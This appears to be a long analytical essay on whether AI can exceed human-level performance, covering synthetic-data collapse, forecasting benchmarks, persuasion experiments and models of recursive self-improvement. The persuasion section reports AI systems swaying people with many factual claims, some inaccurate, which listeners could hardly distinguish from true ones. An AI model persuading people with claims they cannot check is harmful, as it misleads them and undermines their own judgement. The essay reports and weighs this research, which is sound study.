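Models themselves can produce any amount of text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. It is less clear whether a model can learn anything from text that another model wrote.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a remark about translation into more than 100 languages.

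When each model is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare facts tend to disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If the fact is missing, the next model cannot learn it, and neither can any later one.

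However, developers don't have to discard the original text. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor damage when they kept a random 10 per cent of it in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues developed the point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), partly by analysing linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. In that model, the error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the last, because every round adds the same amount. If the data accumulate instead, round n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value.

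More recent work still seems to disagree about this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse follows if machine-made data replace the real data, and argues that keeping even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of machine-made data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions in the research literature. The strictest counts any error above what real data alone would give as collapse, while others require the model to lose rare cases or invent things that the real data never contained. A little machine-written text could easily cause collapse under the strictest definition but not under these others.

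The largest practical test is more encouraging. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary web pages, some on pages that another model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers, and some on textbooks written by a model. When the data sets were large, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same prediction error as ordinary pages alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Rewritten pages alone had no such advantage, and model-written textbooks alone did noticeably worse than ordinary pages.

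This probably overstates the benefit for a leading developer. The ordinary pages in the comparison were unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad writing, which developers already do by filtering. Each model also learned from machine-written text for only one generation. Still, mixing human and machine-written text is close to what companies do. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models trained partly on machine-made data.

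Machine-written text can therefore extend the supply of human-written text, at least for a while, but it is a poorer source of new facts. A developer can keep an archive of the web from before chatbots, but a model also needs information about recent events, and recent pages are the most likely to contain other models' mistakes.

### Problems with checkable answers

A model's own text becomes much more useful if something outside the model can check which parts are right. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can learn from its own games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned by imitating human players, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, David Silver and colleagues described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules and random moves.

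Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better move than its neural network's first guess. Training then shifted the network's guesses towards the moves the search chose, and its forecasts of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network on the games of human experts. This network was better at predicting experts' moves but was the weaker player.

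AlphaGo Zero showed that a system can surpass human skill without human examples, at least in a game. Developers now use a related method, reinforcement learning, to train language models on mathematics and programming. The method works by rewarding successes, so the model must sometimes succeed. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, it has a 47 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, but if it never solves the problem, it learns nothing. Language models therefore still need human text to get started, unlike AlphaGo Zero. After that, developers mainly need compute and a supply of problems.

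Some of the fastest progress in AI since then has been in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

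The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which had 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise, because even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent would have been only about 9 per cent of the remaining problems. OpenAI financed FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so its model's score deserves some caution.

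The rise shows that ability in one domain can grow very quickly while the supply of human text hardly grows. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by only 3 per cent a year. OpenAI has not published its training methods in enough detail to establish how much of the progress came from checkable problems.

### Learning from slow trials

For much of what people want to know, nobody can write a program that checks the answer. A computer can play millions of games of Go in days because a simulated game of Go is a real game. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that a simulation of the world is only as good as the assumptions people build into it. A car trained in a simulator may fail in a situation that no one thought to include.

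Tests on real roads take a long time because serious accidents are rare. American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate r, their chance of driving m miles without a death would be e^(−rm), which falls to 5 per cent when rm is about 3. So a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death before its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation for the research institute RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Ten thousand cars would need less than seven weeks, but few cities would allow that many cars that might be dangerous. The need for trials has delayed the technology but not prevented it, and driverless taxis now carry passengers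 in several American cities.

Some practical knowledge is missing from text because nobody wrote it down. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) gives the example of tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, and says that a computer can't learn from what isn't there. Companies have started to collect such data. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a firm that recruits people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, and sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots. This works, but the firm can collect data only as fast as people perform the tasks.

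A machine that learned more from each example would need fewer examples. The AI Futures Project attributes the slow progress of driverless cars to inefficient learning, but it expects data efficiency to improve along with other abilities. It adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that an efficient enough learner could learn a lot about people from them.

Language models learn from far more words than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 learned from about 12 trillion, at least 120,000 times as many. The fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues found would still leave a model needing more than 20,000 times as many words as a child.

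A reader of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* calls humans an "existence proof" that far more efficient learning is possible. The author replies that evolution may have done much of the learning in advance, leaving a child to make only the final adjustments. That is surely part of the explanation, but the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, and much of it concerns other parts of the body, such as the liver and bones. It could hold good methods of learning, but hardly a detailed picture of the world. Engineers might find comparable methods, though evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find its own.

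Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that children learn by interacting with the physical world, not by reading trillions of words, as the Korean newspaper 아시아경제 reports in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*. If he is right, the comparison of word counts exaggerates how efficient children are, and a text-only model may never match them. Some evidence suggests that machines can learn from little experience in a narrow setting. EfficientZero, a program from 2021, exceeded the average human score on a standard set of Atari video games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. Nothing comparable exists for language or driving. Machines seem likely to become much more data-efficient, but nobody knows whether they will become as efficient as people.

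Even if a machine could learn to drive in twenty hours, its makers would still need to test it over hundreds of millions of miles to show that it was as safe as a person. Society lets a teenager drive after a short exam because millions of other teenagers have shown roughly how dangerous teenage drivers are, but a new kind of machine has no such record.

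## Forecasting and persuasion: a predicted ceiling at human level, tested

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people already do many real-world tasks about as well as anyone could, so even better data can't take a machine far beyond them. They accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but they think few tasks outside such games leave so much room to improve on human performance. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers can already test both predictions, and neither depends on whether superintelligence is a coherent idea.

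### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is irreducible error, the error that remains however able the predictor, because the outcome is partly random. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, which averages 0.21. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

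q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second is the forecaster's mistake, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who knows nothing about this coin and always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, while someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.22. The second person has made three quarters of the possible improvement, and even a superintelligence could lower the score by only another 0.01.

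How much error is irreducible, however, depends on what the forecaster can find out. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues built a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up. For someone who can measure the toss precisely enough, the coin is hardly random. Elections probably involve some uncertainty that a forecaster could reduce and some that no forecaster could. A better forecaster could learn more from the polls, but could not find out what an undecided voter will choose.

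### Whether the limit is at the human level

The AI Futures Project agrees that irreducible error exists and that forecasting is a good example of it, but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. People have repeatedly mistaken the best current forecasters for the best possible ones. In 1980, the obvious choice would have been professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified a small group of "superforecasters" who outperformed them, and teams of superforecasters then outperformed individual ones. The group adds that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible forecasters, because life on the African savannah did not reward low Brier scores, which measure the error in probability forecasts.

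The history is a good reason to doubt that today's teams have reached the limit. The argument from evolution is weaker. Evolution did not reward anyone for playing noughts and crosses either, yet any attentive adult can play it perfectly, so no machine can do better. People can perform a task as well as possible if it is easy enough, or if the result is mostly luck.

Daniel Reeves thinks AI may be unable to forecast much better than the best humans. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and film takings. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that these small percentages represent large gains. In the sports data, the market's lead over the statistical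 model was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain. Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

Sport is a special case, as Alexander argues, but elections resemble it in one respect. Parties adjust their policies until they have a chance of winning, so elections tend to be close and therefore hard to predict.

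### ForecastBench

In late 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of AI systems on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). A forecaster who was always 91 per cent sure, and right 91 per cent of the time, would score about 0.08. At 89 per cent the score would be about 0.10. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to catch up in late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

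They apparently did so a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the test's questions come from data series such as share prices. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about one-off events. The top system, from the firm Cassi AI, looks up recent news, combines the forecasts of several models and has another model assess their reasoning. On the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

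The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results do not prove equality, because a test can miss a real difference. The confidence intervals of many entries overlap substantially, and the institute says the results fit parity better than superiority.

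Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises a more serious problem in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone, and hardly updated them. The institute compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it warns becomes less reliable with time. The company obviously has an interest in the matter, but its own research found that teams consistently beat individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

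The market questions also reveal less about forecasting skill than they seem to, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, so the model did little more than copy them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 forecasters and found that 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 would have passed an ordinary 5 per cent test by luck even if all 527 had been exactly as good as the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price, so anyone could have roughly matched both by copying it. Their ranking on these questions is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better.

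### Teams against teams

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a better test of the prediction, because it compares a team of ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten AI bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 both teams forecast the same 99 events, and the organisers combined each team's answers, taking the median for yes-or-no questions. They hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

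A negative score means that the professionals won. The scale is logarithmic, so for yes-or-no questions a score of −20 means the bots gave roughly 18 per cent less probability to what happened. The results up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the summer score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

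| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots nearly closed a large gap within about a year, but they have not passed the human team. Professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in spring and six in summer. The questions covered business, sport and science as well as geopolitics, so the test does not match the prediction exactly.

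These results can't yet show whether there is a ceiling. The bots should stop at about the human team's level if that team is near the limit of what anyone can know, and pass it otherwise. Both theories predict a score close to zero for a while, and the change between spring and summer was too small to favour either. A lead of five points would probably show up in a season or two. But judging by the spread of the spring scores, a lead of one point would take about 1,300 questions to establish, or thirteen seasons at 99 questions each.

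In spring 2026 an AI system came third in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In the next Cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter, so these results are weak evidence of how AI compares with them. With so many entrants, the winner is also likely to be lucky as well as good. The scoring rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which should favour a program that can update its forecasts day and night. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the startups Liang beat, concedes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the results are "more like exhibition results" than those of strict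 contests.

### Distant and conditional questions

Better forecasters can often see further ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But some systems can't be predicted beyond a certain point, however skilled the forecaster. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic. If politics has a similar limit, AI systems might beat people on questions about next year but not on questions about 2040.

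The Metaculus Cup runs for only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. It will remain hard to test because nobody can score a forecast for 2031 until 2031, and by then the model that made it will probably have been replaced several times.

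AI systems also seem weaker at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. Governments often need such forecasts to predict what a policy would do before they adopt it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was improving at these questions but was still behind the best superforecasters.

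### The persuasion experiments

AI has gone further beyond people in persuasion than in forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. The researchers published their plans in advance and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

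In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

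| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The other rows use pooled results, so the rows do not add up to exactly the same total. The AI moved people by about 13 points overall.

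The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they were one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made its answers shorter and slower. It normally answered in less than a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When it had to write about 55 words and take about 92 seconds, it was level with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6).

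Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it makes more factual claims. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The experiment limited speed and length but did not vary the number of claims separately, so the evidence that claims matter more than words is less certain.

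In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

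### Whether the prediction has failed

The forecasting half of the prediction still holds at the end of 2026. AI systems have beaten the human entrants in an open tournament but have only matched a team of professionals. The human benchmark is also changing, because top forecasters already use AI in their research. If a language model counts as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's "simple automated tools", disproving the prediction would require AI to outperform people who use AI, which makes the prediction much easier to defend.

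The persuasion half of the prediction is harder to judge because it is worded in terms of people acting against their own interest. Changing one's mind about a policy is not an act, and it does not usually harm anyone's interests. A donation is an act and leaves the donor with less money, but people often give to charity without any persuasion because they care about the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in their essay about an earlier test in which people could give up a bonus to charity. Giving 21 pence to sick or hungry children seems a poor example of acting against one's own interest, unless interests are purely financial.

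A proper test would try to get people to do something they would later regret, such as buying a bad investment or giving a stranger their password. Ethics committees are unlikely to allow this with serious stakes, so the first good evidence may come from fraud cases. The experiments also compared the AI with individuals, not teams. Five debaters typing at once could have written almost as many words as the AI, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could paste in prepared answers. A well-organised team might have come closer to matching the AI.

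The literal prediction about persuasion has held, but the reasoning behind it looks wrong. If trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, an AI could not have moved opinions about 50% further than champion debaters did. Irreducible error is also a poor explanation for a limit on persuasion, because it limits how well anyone can predict a random event, while persuasion is limited by how far people are willing to change their minds.

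If the prediction clearly failed, Narayanan and Kapoor would lose one of their reasons for thinking that AI can't far outperform people at tasks other than games, but their main thesis would not be refuted.

### Speed and volume

Someone defending a human ceiling could point to the slowed-down AI, which was no more persuasive per word than a coached debater. Perhaps it understands people no better than the debater does and only types faster. Forecasting offers similar evidence. The Preseen collaborator who wrote Telling the Future's post thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that it makes up for this by doing a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. A skilled person with enough time and a translator could have done the same.

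This is a difference of degree, but it can still be important. Much of the strength of chess programs comes from examining far more positions than a person can, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that they play only at a human level. Speed should count in the same way when we judge persuasion.

A large enough difference of degree can also make new things possible. Talking to a million voters for 14 minutes each would take about 233,000 hours. At the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, that would cost £33 million, and a campaign would have to find and train thousands of canvassers. With AI, the campaign could run as many copies as its computers could handle, probably at a small fraction of the price. A superforecasting team can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, whereas the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, people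 can get forecasts for decisions that would never have justified hiring a team.

A campaign that can persuade people at little cost still needs an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. They paid their participants about £12 an hour, and a campaign that wanted a million voters to chat with its AI for 14 minutes would have to find another way to keep them in the conversation.

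## AI systems doing AI research

Unlike a system that forecasts elections, a system that does AI research well might contribute to a better successor, which could then do the research better still. The British mathematician I. J. Good based an argument on this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded, as quoted by Thorstad, that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

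The strongest claim for AI as an exceptional technology is that AI systems could do AI research themselves. The number and ability of human researchers have limited progress in every other technology on record, but they would no longer limit progress in AI if AI systems did the research.

Using a technology to improve itself is not new. Machine tools make the parts of better machine tools, and engineers have used computers to design chips for about half a century. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably feed back into their own development in some way. But faster chips only made the design software run faster, and did not supply more engineers or better ideas. Thorstad cites an estimate that chipmakers had to put 18 times as much effort into research to keep up their usual rate of progress between 1971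 and 2014. In Good's loop, the machine also supplies the research effort.

### A simple model of the loop

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A better designer makes better designs, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, knowing that a feedback loop exists is not enough to know how fast growth will be.

A simple model shows what it depends on. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles whenever cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles. Quality here means how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. To double quality, researchers have to multiply their total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. If AI systems do that work, they have also become twice as productive since the previous doubling. The time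 needed is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last doubling took. If r is 1.5, this factor is 0.79. The doublings come faster and faster, and infinitely many of them fit into 1/(1 − 0.79), or about 4.8, times the length of the first. If r is 0.7, the factor is 1.35 and progress slows down, even though machines do all the research. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

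| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53 years |

No software can become infinitely good, so r would eventually have to fall. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population data. The curve reached infinity in 2026, but actual population growth slowed. Still, ten doublings would make software about a thousand times better, and if that happened in under five years, it would disrupt most plans based on the history of electricity, even if progress then stopped.

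### Why computing power could hold the loop back

In the model, research requires only thought. In practice AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models, which takes chips, so researchers who think twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

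To allow for this, suppose that each doubling in software quality produces b doublings in research effort, where b was 1 in the simple model. Each doubling in software quality then takes 2^(1/r − b) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r × b is greater than 1. If r is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the factor is 1.12, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. If experiments limit research completely, b is zero and the factor rises to 1.59 for the same r.

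There are some good replies to this. Better researchers choose their experiments more carefully, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Companies are also still adding chips, though they may not have enough electricity and money to keep up the recent pace for long. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for the computing used in experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

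Compute for the final training run could be a tighter limit. Some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but better algorithms then add no capability until the developer gets more chips.

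AI systems may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half, then stops falling until someone improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. While it lasted, a spurt would look like the start of an explosion, so a year or two of rapid progress would not be enough to tell the two apart.

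### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad aims his criticism at very large claims. He quotes a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He argues that anyone who predicts something so extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing physics permits it isn't enough.

That seems right about Bostrom's model and Good's "unquestionably". But AI could be exceptional with much less growth than this. If research on AI went five times as fast for five years, earlier technologies would be a poor guide to the result. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond what people already know.

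Thorstad's main reason for expecting diminishing returns is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, which leaves harder ones for later. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the slowdown comes from the difficulty of the remaining problems, not from the researchers, so it would affect machines too.

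He also gives the example of chips, but it supports him less than it appears to. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years. That makes r about 5, far above 1, even though ideas were becoming harder to find. There was no explosion because people did the research, and doubling the transistors did not double the number of engineers. So progress can accelerate while research productivity falls, and the argument depends on whether r × b is above or below 1 for AI.

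Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and protein folding. Whether gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. Every 400 points added to a chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which kind of scale suits the ability to do AI research, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

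His bottleneck argument applies the same weak-links argument to research. The arithmetic is correct, but if engineers could speed up all but a tenth of the process, the remaining tenth would limit the speedup to tenfold, which would still allow a decade of AI research in a year. Bottlenecks are strong evidence against an infinite explosion but weaker evidence against one large enough to matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem in a 2025 essay that the AI Futures Project quotes. AI researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, even though the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years. They neglected neural networks for decades, and most of them have worked on transformers for most of the past decade. A study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. AI systems that learned research from existing papers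 might crowd around the same ideas even more. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen but sees no sign that crowding has slowed the field so far.

### How much of the research AI does

By some definitions, recursive self-improvement has already begun. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term whenever AI models help build better models, while others require the models to work entirely without people, or the feedback to be strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. AI laboratories already meet the first definition. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into its products. Anthropic does not claim to have a system that designs its own successor.

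The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code soon became the constraint. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and in September Anthropic published a more ambitious one. According to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and an outsider can't easily check what counts as leading.

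OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. The intern still needs supervision. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Still, OpenAI's researchers seem to find the systems useful. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending doesn't measure results, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let it grow that fast if the researchers got nothing for it.

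The systems look weaker when they work alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A second model did about as well on one of the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor titled their essay on the two case studies "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". The study covers only two cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, but it is one of the few tests in which independent experts judged whole pieces of research.

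In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, most of them by people. METR estimated that a further gain of 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. According to The Decoder, AI agents had so far made only small contributions.

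Choosing what to try next is a large part of research, and AI models have become better at it. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made better choices than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic ran this test itself, so the result deserves less weight than one from an outside test.

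### METR's measurement at Anthropic

None of this shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. In its August 2026 risk report, it said that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, according to the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card gives a speed-up of 1.5-fold or more.

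METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and saw data on computing, staff numbers and models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

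METR concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. The estimated speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

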